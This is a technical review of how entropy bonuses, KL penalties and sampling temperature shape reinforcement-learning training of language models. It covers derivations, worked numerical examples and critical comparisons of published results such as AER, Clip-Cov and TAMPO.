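With two tokens of probability 0.8 and 0.2, an ordinary policy gradient step with η = 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.007 nats if only the likely token earns a reward of 1, and raises it by the same amount if only the unlikely token does. In the second case, entropy starts to fall once training has made the rewarded token the more likely of the two.

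The covariance is positive in practice because a pretrained model tends to be right where it is confident, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B on its own fresh samples, treating each whole response as one action. It stayed positive and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. Their abstract describes the match between covariance and entropy change as exact, but the experiment shows two curves with similar shapes. The derivation also assumes that each prefix has independent logits, whereas a real network shares its parameters across prefixes. It averages over the policy's own samples, so it does not cover rollouts sampled at a different temperature, which can change entropy differently.

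### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy R and token entropy H during training:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve, accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 nats adds 0.54a to accuracy, but a fall from 0.1 to zero adds only 0.11a. For the Qwen2.5 models, constants fitted on the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

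The fit forecasts impressively well, but it does not show that a model has to give up entropy to gain accuracy. Over a run, accuracy rises and entropy falls until both level off, so a smooth curve will connect them whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other models and off-policy data have produced different patterns.

Jin and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly by holding entropy near its starting value while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, kept rising and passed that of a run whose entropy had collapsed. The ceiling b − a therefore applies at most to runs that do not control entropy.

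They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training. The fitted curve predicts a strong negative correlation on every benchmark. The measured correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but 0.05 on AIME 2025 and 0.42 on AIME 2024.

The accuracy measure also matters. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right, so it benefits from variety, whereas mean@k is the average accuracy of the k answers. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to mean@32. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their accuracy rankings did not follow their entropy rankings. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training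 and still reached 71.0% on the MATH500 test at 7 billion parameters, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

### What fixed weights do

A constant entropy weight α can keep entropy from falling, but the effect is sensitive to its value. Cui and colleagues tried four values. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus had little effect on entropy, and at 0.01, entropy rose rapidly instead of settling. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than with other approaches.

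In Jiang and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy exploded around step 40 with a weight of 0.005 but not with 0.001. So 0.005 worked in one setup and failed in another, and in both setups a harmless weight was close to a ruinous one.

The best weight also depends on how difficult the problems are. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several weights on two datasets. A larger weight improved accuracy on hard competition problems and reduced it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. But at a weight of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both and responses became much longer.

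Even a stable entropy bonus may improve accuracy only slightly. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, training with an ordinary entropy term in the loss gave an average accuracy of 44.5% over five mathematics benchmarks, against 44.2% for the same algorithm without it. The bonus may still help in other ways. Jin and colleagues found that training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B overconfident and narrowed the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers. Entropy weights of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced both effects, and a weight of −0.001, which penalises entropy, made both worse.

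### Why a large vocabulary makes the bonus fragile

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which tokens receive them. Suppose a model is almost certain of the next token and the entropy bonus moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. Splitting that 1% between two sensible alternatives raises entropy to 0.063 nats. Spreading it evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens raises it to 0.171 nats, nearly three times as much. The bonus is therefore larger when the probability is spread across the whole vocabulary, even though most of those tokens make no sense in context.

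The damage grows with response length. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, only about one in 23,000 responses of 1,000 tokens will contain no nonsense. A nonsense token also makes the following ones harder to predict, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty compounds from token to token. They contrast language models with simulated robots such as Hopper and Walker, which are common test cases for entropy bonuses and choose actions in three to six dimensions for at most about a thousand steps.

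On an AIME 2024 problem, the model whose entropy had exploded had a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary for its first token. Its answer was largely meaningless, with high entropy at almost every position. Before training, only a few positions had high entropy, often words such as "Then" that steer the reasoning.

The optimum of the objective does not explain this explosion. At a weight of 0.005 on the token average, even completely random output, at the maximum of 11.5 nats per token, earns a bonus of only 0.058. A policy that answers one prompt in ten correctly already scores higher, because each correct answer earns 1. (If the code summed entropy over 1,000 tokens instead of averaging it, the bonus would be about 58, and random output really would win.)

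The failure more likely comes from the training dynamics. When every rollout for a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so only the entropy bonus and any KL penalty contribute to the gradient for that prompt. The bonus makes the output more random, which produces more prompts with no correct rollouts. Once this cycle begins, even a small entropy weight can change the model a lot, especially with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each gradient by its recent size.

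Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, computes entropy only over the most probable tokens, those that together reach a set share of the probability, and only at the positions in each response where this entropy is highest. It then penalises the squared distance between the average of these entropies and its value at the start of training, so the objective no longer always rewards higher entropy. SIREN averaged 46.1% on the five benchmarks. Its lead was larger with a majority vote over several answers, at 54.6% against 49.2% for an ordinary entropy term in the loss.

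### Adaptive weights

An adaptive scheme fixes a target for the entropy and lets α move, much as the KL controller fixes a target divergence and lets β move. Jin and colleagues describe a rule from He and colleagues (2025). If H_k is the entropy at step k, H* is the target and s is a small step size, then

α_k = c_k if H_k < H*, and 0 otherwise

c_{k+1} = c_k + s if H_k < H*, and c_k − s otherwise

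The bonus is active only while entropy is below the target, and it gets stronger the longer entropy stays there. In the run by Jin and colleagues, entropy first fell sharply, then climbed back and fluctuated around the target. The rule as written sets no lower limit on c, so a long period above the target can make c negative. When entropy next drops below the target, the bonus would then push entropy down further until c becomes positive again.

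The adaptive entropy regularisation of Zhang and colleagues, AER for short, has a floor at zero:

α_{t+1} = max( 0, α_t + s · sign(H* − H_t) )

In AER, the bonus weakens one step at a time once entropy passes the target H*, rather than switching off at once. AER also sets H* to a fixed fraction of the entropy at the first training step, because that entropy varies with the base model, the data and the sampling temperature. The same absolute target, such as 0.2 nats, could therefore be a tight limit for one run and irrelevant to another.

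AER then divides the bonus among prompts. If g is the share of a prompt's rollouts that are correct and ρ is a chosen cut-off, the prompt's weight is

α_t · max(0, ρ − g) / ρ

With ρ = 0.5, a prompt with one correct rollout in eight gets three quarters of the full weight, and a prompt with four or more correct gets none. The bonus therefore goes to hard prompts, to encourage exploration where the model has yet to find good answers. However, Cui and colleagues found that easy prompts had higher covariance, so they probably contribute more to the fall in entropy.

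The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four mathematics benchmarks. Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues, blocks updates to a few tokens with high covariance.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 43.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO with AER | 51.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 46.0 | 66.0 |
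| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO with Clip-Cov | 55.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO with AER | 55.4 | 76.0 |

AER beats plain GRPO by 7 to 9 points at pass@1, but it beats Clip-Cov by at most 1 point, and two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. The results are good evidence for controlling entropy, but much weaker evidence for using a bonus to do it.

### Is the bonus needed?

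Yang and colleagues report that runs have achieved strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses, and conclude that the importance of the bonus depends heavily on context. This is partly because other settings can also control entropy, even when α = 0.

Cui and colleagues used their covariance account to design two alternatives, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov blocks updates from a few tokens chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. This penalty measures departure from the policy that generated the batch, so its coefficient is not β. Both methods act on at most a few tokens in a thousand, but they changed the whole course of entropy. KL-Cov raised average accuracy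 over seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% at 7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 52.2% at 32 billion.

Later results for Clip-Cov are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, reports that Clip-Cov held entropy to a slow decline, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after every earlier attempt had failed. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Clip-Cov scored 43.0%, compared with 44.2% for the algorithm without it. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter run with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses had grown to the maximum length, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every rollout failed, most updates carried no reward signal and Clip-Cov had few tokens to act on.

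The clipping limits in PPO and GRPO also affect entropy. They keep one batch from changing a token's probability too much, usually by clipping the ratio of new to old probability to between 0.8 and 1.2. Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit to 1.28 prevented entropy collapse and even increased entropy, because the probabilities of unlikely tokens with positive advantage could rise further. Lowering the bottom limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because the probabilities of unlikely tokens with negative advantage could fall further. Making more updates on each batch sped up whichever change in entropy the limits favoured. Less varied training data generally lowered entropy.

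*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* similarly finds that suitable clipping limits can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Cui and colleagues found that the higher upper limit helped at first, but their runs with it later became unstable and lost accuracy. They also found no relation between the entropy level their own methods maintained and a model's accuracy, which leaves open what level an adaptive weight should target.

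## What does the sampling temperature control when training uses it too?

With matched temperatures, the sampler and the learner are both π_T, and the run maximises the expected reward of that tempered policy:

J_T = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π_T

Without penalties, the highest value J_T can reach is the same at every T, but the temperature affects how training reaches it.

### The gradient with matched temperatures

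At temperature T, the log-probability of a token a is

log π_T(a) = z_a / T − log Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Differentiating the last term gives the average of the logit gradients under π_T, again divided by T. The two terms combine into

∇log π_T(a) = (1/T) ( ∇z_a − Σ_u π_T(u) ∇z_u )

The bracket averages to zero when a is sampled from π_T, so a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as it does at T = 1. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) likewise point out in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that a learner that computes softmax(z/T) has exactly the sampler's distribution, which removes the bias that a mismatch would cause.

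Raising the sampling temperature makes a rare token come up more often but shrinks the gradient from each draw. In the two-token example, where B has a probability of 0.2 and is the only token that earns a reward, the expected gradient on B's logit is 0.16 at T = 1. At T = 2, B is drawn a third of the time, but each draw contributes a gradient of only ½ × 0.67 = 0.33, so the average is 0.11. At T = 0.5, each draw of B contributes 2 × 0.94 = 1.88, but B is drawn only 6% of the time, so the average is again 0.11.

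### Why the best policy is the same at every T

The tempered policy depends on the logits z and the temperature T only through the scaled logits w = z/T. If the model can set its logits freely at every prefix, it can produce any w at any temperature by setting z = Tw. For example, logits of (2, 0) at T = 1 and (4, 0) at T = 2 give the same token probabilities, and therefore the same expected reward. Most transformers can make this change by scaling the learned gain in their last normalisation layer, which scales every logit.

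In the three-answer example, where A is wrong and B and C are correct, any mixture of B and C earns the maximum reward of 1 at every T. An entropy weight of 0.5 would leave A with a probability of 0.06, and a KL coefficient of 0.5 would leave it with 0.24. A matched temperature of 2 leaves it with 0, because training keeps widening the gap between A's logit and the other two until A's probability vanishes. This takes a gap twice as wide as at T = 1. So, unlike β and α, T does not keep the policy from becoming deterministic.

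### Temperature and step size

Let g be the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the scaled logits w = z/T. The gradient with respect to z is g/T, so a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes z by ηg/T and w by ηg/T². For free logits, a matched run at temperature T from logits z₀ therefore follows exactly the same path in w as a run at T = 1 from logits z₀/T with learning rate η/T². With the same g and η, a step at T = 0.6 changes w four times as much as a step at T = 1.2.

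Adam removes one of the two factors of 1/T, because its rescaling largely cancels any constant factor in the gradients. The change in w is then proportional to η/T, so the step at T = 0.6 is only twice as large as at T = 1.2. Wang and colleagues also saw this normalisation in a different experiment, where halving a constant part of the advantages halved the change in entropy under plain gradient steps but reduced it by only about an eighth under Adam.

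A temperature ablation that keeps the learning rate fixed changes both the randomness of the rollouts and the effective step size. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to T with Adam, or to T² with plain gradient steps, would make the comparison cleaner.

The equivalence also implies that a higher temperature raises entropy at the start but doesn't stop training from lowering it afterward. One experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to testing this directly. They divided the logits of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.2 before training and then sampled from the altered model at T = 1, which is the same as matched training at T = 1.2 except for step size. Entropy on a fixed set of responses rose from 0.30 to 0.40 nats, then fell back to 0.30 over 50 training steps. In a much longer run at T = 1.2, *Scaling Up RL* also found that a high sampling temperature delayed entropy collapse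 but didn't prevent it.

Training tends to enlarge the gaps between logits, so T would have to keep rising to hold the entropy of π_T constant. This is a reason to try rising temperature schedules, but the underlying model still becomes steadily more deterministic.

### Which responses training sees

For a whole response, the slope of the log-probability with respect to temperature is

d/dT log π_T(y) = −(1/T²) Σ_t [ z(y_t) − average logit under π_T ]

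*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula and shows that a typical response has a single temperature at which it is most likely. At that temperature, the sum of its tokens' logits equals the average sum that sampling would give. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens has no such temperature, because it keeps getting more likely as T approaches zero.

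A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose a correct token that has a low probability, but also more likely to make mistakes on routine tokens. Whether it produces more correct answers therefore depends on where the model goes wrong. Suppose a correct response requires one decisive choice and 50 routine ones. At T = 1, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.05 for the decisive choice and gets each routine choice right 99% of the time. Raising T to 1.5 increases the chance of getting the decisive choice right to 0.12, but reduces the chance of getting all 50 routine choices right from 0.61 to 0.10. The overall success rate is 0.7% at T = 0.6, 3.0% at T = 1, 2.7% at T = 1.2 and 1.3% at T = 1.5.

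The success rate matters in GRPO because a group provides no reward signal unless it contains both successes and failures. With success rate p and K rollouts, the chance that every rollout fails is (1 − p)^K. For eight rollouts, this is 66% at p = 0.05 and 43% at p = 0.10. Doubling the group to 16 at p = 0.05 gives 44%, so a temperature that doubled the success rate on a hard prompt would reduce the chance of an all-failure group about as much as doubling the number of rollouts.

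The same arithmetic applies to easy prompts. At p = 0.95, 66% of groups are all correct. Raising the temperature enough to lower p to 0.90 cuts this to 43%, so more groups provide a training signal, although the extra failures may only be slips the model would not make at a lower temperature.

### What happens at different fixed temperatures

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* compared T = 0.6 with T = 1.2 while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Early in training, the run at 0.6 became unstable, and its average reward and AIME 2024 score dropped. The run at 1.2 started with lower rewards but improved steadily and overtook it. The higher temperature also gave better reward progress and steadier validation scores when NVIDIA repeated the comparison near the end of training, even though one might expect a strong model to benefit from less exploration by then. NVIDIA warns that the result may not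 carry over to other models.

NVIDIA attributes the early failure at T = 0.6 to a lack of variety in the rollouts. If the learner applied T, step size is another possible cause, because with Adam the scaled logits moved about twice as far per update at 0.6 as at 1.2. The effect of clipping would also depend on T. The run made four updates per batch and clipped probability ratios at 1.4, so a rare token's unscaled logit could rise by about 0.40 before reaching that limit at T = 1.2, but by only 0.20 at T = 0.6.

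In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested three temperatures on a 7-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They used GRPO with no KL penalty and made a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect. The table shows the results of one stage of training on mathematics problems. Scores are percentages, measured at an inference temperature of 0.6.

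| Training T | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

A temperature of 0.6 was clearly too low, at least on AIME 2025. The evidence for 0.85 over 1.0 is weaker. Those two runs were level on AIME 2025, and the 2.3-point gap on AIME 2024 is only moderately large given a standard deviation of 0.7 points from sampling the answers alone. The results also don't show how much scores would vary between training runs at the same temperature.

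Liu and colleagues recommend choosing T so that the temperature-adjusted entropy stays around 0.3. This target transfers between models better than a fixed T, since models differ in how confident they are at the start. It does not clearly distinguish their two better runs, because entropy in the run at T = 1.0 also passed through 0.3 as it fell. Entropy rose in the run at 0.85, which shows that T alone does not determine whether entropy rises or falls. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the higher rewards at 0.85 led the model to keep exploring, while early rewards about 3 to 4% lower at 1.0 pushed it towards safer choices.

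Neither team states whether its learner applied T. Both used verl, whose standard training code divides the logits by the rollout temperature, so both learners probably did. Liu and colleagues also report a temperature-adjusted entropy, which is consistent with this.

### Mixing temperatures

A single prompt can also receive rollouts at several temperatures. If the learner computes each response's probability at the temperature used to sample it, the run maximises the average of J_T over those temperatures. With a shared group mean, a response's advantage partly depends on its temperature, because a response sampled at a low temperature gets a higher advantage when those sampled at higher temperatures fail. This adds noise to the update but doesn't bias its direction, provided the learner matches the sampling temperatures.

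Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with mixtures of sampling temperatures and tested it on MATH500 in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*. Runs at a single temperature trained satisfactorily only below about 1.4. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 improved as quickly as the fastest of these runs and passed it at step 95. Accuracy still matched the best single temperature when they combined T = 1.0 with four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1. When the four temperatures were between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy fell only from 0.56 to 0.51.

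It is surprising that training tolerates useless rollouts, but the group mean may partly explain it. When all the other responses in a group are correct, a failed response sampled at high temperature lowers the mean and makes the group's advantages nonzero, so the model still learns something from the low-temperature responses. Mixing temperatures therefore looks like a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know the right T, although it uses part of the sampling compute on poor responses.

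Zhuang and colleagues also varied the temperature within a response, using a higher value where next-token entropy was high and a lower one elsewhere. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 23.5%, compared with about 18% at fixed temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. But the share of AIME 2025 problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts was only 41%, compared with 52% and 53% at the fixed temperatures. On a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method did well for about 100 steps and then declined sharply. Using the higher temperature for half the tokens and the lower one for the other half fixed the problem.

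In the token-level runs, the learner used the temperature at which each token was sampled, and a version that did not do this was less stable. Zhuang and colleagues do not say whether the learner did the same for the mixtures of whole responses.

In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the difference in reward between temperatures as a training signal. They sample half of each group's rollouts at a low temperature and half at a higher one, and treat the difference in reward as the gain from exploration. They assign this gain to individual tokens according to how far the next-token distributions at the two temperatures diverge. They report reaching the same accuracy as strong baselines up to 36% faster with the same number of rollouts.

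### Changing the temperature during training

Zhuang and colleagues compared ways of raising T over a run. Adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a linear increase, while adding 0.05 every 25 steps reduced accuracy and shortened the responses. They argue that the smaller, more frequent increases added uncertainty before the model had absorbed the previous one. Variation between runs seems a likelier explanation, because both stepped schedules raise T at the same average rate, and a linear increase is the limit of ever smaller, more frequent steps. If frequent increases were harmful, the linear schedule should have done worst.

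Dang and colleagues' method, TAMPO, uses rewards to choose the temperature. It keeps a score for each of ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. After each batch, it computes how likely each response would have been at each temperature. It raises the scores of temperatures that favour responses with positive advantage, lowers the scores of those that favour responses with negative advantage, and draws the next temperature from the better-scoring candidates. This requires no extra rollouts, since the same logits give the probabilities at every temperature.

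They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 200 steps and tested it at T = 1.0 on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Training temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 57.8 |
| 0.9 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| 1.2 | 41.6 | 61.1 |
| 1.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Linear rise from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.7 |
| TAMPO | 44.5 | 63.8 |

The fixed temperatures differ by only one point at pass@1, much less than NVIDIA's results would suggest. TAMPO beats the linear rise by 1.7 points, but 1.3 of those come from AIME 2024, where it leads by 6.6 points, or two problems out of 30. TAMPO is also sensitive to its settings. When it always picked the top-scoring temperature instead of sampling among the best, its average fell to 40.9%, below every fixed temperature.

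The learned temperature started at about 1.3 and gradually fell, unlike the rising schedules. NVIDIA's late-stage comparison supported keeping T high. These experiments do not settle whether a schedule should raise or lower the temperature.

As written, TAMPO is matched, because its objective uses π_T throughout, but one of its measurements is hard to reconcile with exact matching. If responses come from π_T, the slope of their log-probability with respect to temperature averages to zero at T, so a long response should be most likely at a temperature close to the one that produced it. Dang and colleagues instead found that most responses sampled at 1.5 were most likely at temperatures well below 1.5, and most of those sampled at 0.9 were most likely at temperatures well above 0.9. The sampler may have differed from π_T in some other way.

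*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) uses a second policy to choose the temperature for each token based on the language model's internal state. Reinforcement learning trains this policy together with the language model, so someone deploying the model has to either keep the second policy or choose a temperature to replace it.

### Deploying at another temperature

A model trained at T and deployed at another temperature, D, produces a different distribution from the one that training optimised:

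π_D(v) ∝ π_T(v)^(T/D)

The effect of changing the temperature at deployment depends only on the ratio T/D, where T is the training temperature and D is the deployment temperature. A D below T sharpens the trained policy, and a D above T flattens it. Suppose training at 1.2 teaches the model to prefer the right token to a wrong one by 9 to 1. Deploying it at 0.6 raises the odds to 81 to 1, and the chance of getting ten such choices right rises from 0.35 to 0.88. If the model instead learned the 9 to 1 odds at 0.6, deploying it at 1.0 lowers them to 3.7 to 1, and the chance of getting all ten right falls to 0.09.

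Lowering the temperature helps only where the model already favours the right token. If the right token has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, halving the temperature lowers the right token's probability to 0.31. Halving the temperature also reduces variety among correct responses, turning odds of 2 to 1 between two equally good tokens into 4 to 1. If training has made every wrong response almost impossible, deployment temperature has little effect on accuracy, but it still changes how often each correct response appears.

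Sampling at the training temperature (D = T) deploys exactly the policy that the run trained. Dividing the model's final logits by T after training has the same effect for users who sample at temperature one. Many evaluations deliberately use a different temperature. *Scaling Up RL* trained at 1.2 and tested at 0.6, also restricting sampling to the most probable tokens. Zhuang and colleagues trained their base model at 1.0 or above and measured its average accuracy at 0.2, which raises the trained policy's odds between tokens to at least the fifth power.

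The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that training and deployment temperatures need not be equal. They tested every model at 0.6, yet the one trained at 0.6 scored lowest on all four benchmarks. Training on more varied rollouts apparently helped more than optimising the exact distribution used in testing. They chose 0.6 for testing because it gave better average results. For the starting model, raising the test temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 45.4% but changed the two programming scores by at most 0.3 points.

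Testing all models at the same temperature can also favor those trained at high temperatures. Dang and colleagues tested at 1.0, which flattens the policy trained at 0.9 and sharpens the one trained at 1.5. Part of any advantage from a high training temperature may therefore come from the lower temperature at test time, not from better learning. Testing each model at several temperatures would separate the two effects. This objection applies less to the reward curves in *Scaling Up RL*, because training rewards come from rollouts at the training temperature. In those curves, the higher-temperature run overtook the lower-temperature one despite its noisier sampling.

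## Can one of the three settings stand in for another?

One setting can stand in for another only in special cases. An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty if the reference model gives every response the same probability. Lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole responses has the same effect as reducing the entropy weight if there is no KL penalty. In most other cases, a substitute can match the influence of the reward, but it changes how strongly the reference model's preferences affect the responses.

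### An entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty

Expanding the logarithm splits the KL penalty into two terms:

β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β H(π) + β H(π, π_ref)

The last term contains the cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y), which is large when the policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference. A KL penalty is therefore equivalent to an entropy bonus of weight β plus a penalty of −β log π_ref(y) on each response.

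In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the per-answer penalty is 0.18 for the wrong answer A, 0.80 for B and 1.15 for C. Subtracting these penalties changes the rewards from 0, 1 and 1 to −0.18, 0.20 and −0.15. With the adjusted rewards, an entropy bonus of weight 0.5 gives probabilities of (0.24, 0.51, 0.25), exactly the KL optimum. An entropy bonus can therefore replace a KL penalty, provided that the reward changes too.

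If the reward stays the same, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus match only when the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference is constant, which requires a uniform reference. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) questions the value of pulling a policy towards uniform choice when there are very many actions. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has that many actions at each step.

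A KL penalty towards a uniform reference model differs from an entropy bonus when response length varies. A model that picks every token uniformly, including the token that ends the response, gives a response of L tokens a probability of V^−L, where V is the vocabulary size, so only responses of the same length are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the cross-entropy is 11.5 nats per token. At β = 0.001, a policy with 0.3 nats of entropy per token would incur a KL penalty of about 11.2 on 1,000-token responses, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A response-entropy bonus of the same weight would add 0.3. The KL penalty would therefore strongly favour short responses, while the bonus would slightly favour long ones.

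### The optimum with both terms

With a KL penalty and a bonus on response entropy, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − (α + β) log π(y) ]

The entropy inside the KL penalty adds to the explicit bonus, so log π(y) has the coefficient α + β. Moving the other terms inside the logarithm and normalising, as before, gives

J(π) = (α + β) log Z − (α + β) KL(π ‖ π*)

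π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) exp( r(y)/(α+β) ) / Z

The sum α + β determines how strongly the reward affects the optimum. The optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(α+β), so this ratio determines how much of the reference's preferences remains. Setting α = 0 gives the KL optimum, and setting β = 0 gives the entropy optimum.

With α = β = 0.25, the optimum takes the square root of each reference probability. Multiplying the square roots for B and C by e² ≈ 7.39 and normalising gives probabilities of (0.13, 0.51, 0.36) for A, B and C. The sum α + β is 0.5, the same as when either regulariser is used alone at strength 0.5. A's probability of 0.13 is between the 0.24 it gets with the KL penalty alone and the 0.06 it gets with the entropy bonus alone. The odds of B against C are 1.41 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 under the KL penalty and 1 to 1 under the entropy bonus.

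The bonus can do more harm when there are many wrong answers. If A's reference probability of 0.7 is split evenly among 1,000 wrong answers, taking the square root of each one's probability raises their combined weight from 0.7 to 26.5. Correct answers then get only 18% of the probability, compared with 76% under the KL penalty alone.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the same split to control how strongly a model favours majority opinion. (Its α is the sum α + β here.) In RLHF, the difference between the learned rewards of two responses usually equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer the first response, the odds are 4 to 1. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a KL penalty at β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, about a million to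 one.

Keeping β at 0.1 and adding an entropy weight of 0.9 restores the 4 to 1 ratio, and so does raising β to 1. The two changes have different effects if the reference model makes the second response 10 times as likely as the first. With the entropy bonus, only the tenth root of that factor carries over, so the first response is still 3.2 times as likely as the second. With β = 1, the full factor carries over, and the second response is 2.5 times as likely as the first. A larger β therefore cannot replace the entropy bonus for someone who wants the raters' preferences to outweigh the reference model's probabilities.

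Researchers combined KL and entropy terms before applying the combination to language models. In *Geometric Value Iteration*, Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) define a policy that maximises estimated value with both terms. Their KL term compares the new policy with the previous one, and they note that it vanishes once the iteration converges.

If a run periodically makes the current policy its new reference, and every round reaches its optimum, even a modest entropy bonus eventually erases the original model's preferences. B stays twice as likely as C without the bonus, but with α = β = 0.25, each round takes the square root of what remains of the original reference odds. The policy then tends towards the pure entropy optimum at α = 0.25, about (0.01, 0.50, 0.50).

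### A lower sampling temperature in place of a smaller β

Suppose a model has reached the KL optimum at β = 0.5 and its developer wants the effect of β = 0.25 without training again. Lowering the sampling temperature looks like a cheap way to get it. If T applies to whole responses, it raises each response's probability to the power 1/T:

π*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) exp( r(y)/(βT) )

Sampling at temperature T from a policy trained with KL coefficient β gives the same reward term as retraining with coefficient βT. But it also raises the reference probability to the power 1/T, which retraining would leave unchanged.

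| Policy in the three-answer example | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | Odds of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 |
| The same policy, sampled at T = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 4 to 1 |
| KL optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 2 to 1 |

Lowering the sampling temperature raises the expected reward from 0.76 to 0.85, less than half the gain from retraining. It also makes C rarer, even though C is correct.

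Lowering the sampling temperature can even reduce the reward. Suppose a prompt has one wrong answer with a reference probability of 0.9 and one correct answer with 0.1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45. Sampling from that policy at T = 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.40, because the wrong answer is still more likely. Training at β = 0.25 instead raises it to 0.86.

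Without a KL penalty, response temperature can replace the entropy weight exactly. The entropy optimum is proportional to exp(r/α), so sampling it at temperature T gives exp(r/(αT)), the optimum for an entropy weight of αT. With a KL penalty, sampling the KL-only optimum at T gives the combined optimum for the same β and an entropy weight of β(T − 1). Slocum and colleagues derive this relation for temperatures above one. Below one, the entropy weight is negative. In the table, sampling at T = 0.5 has the same effect as keeping β = 0.5 and adding an entropy penalty with α = −0.25.

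### Mixing logits to change β

A second copy of the model makes it possible to change β without sharpening the reference. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that

π*_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [ π*_β(y) / π_ref(y) ]^λ

The ratio in brackets contains only the effect of the reward, so the power λ scales only that effect. In the three-answer example, λ = 2 means squaring each probability of the β = 0.5 optimum and dividing by the reference probability. After normalising, this gives (0.04, 0.64, 0.32), the same distribution as retraining at β = 0.25.

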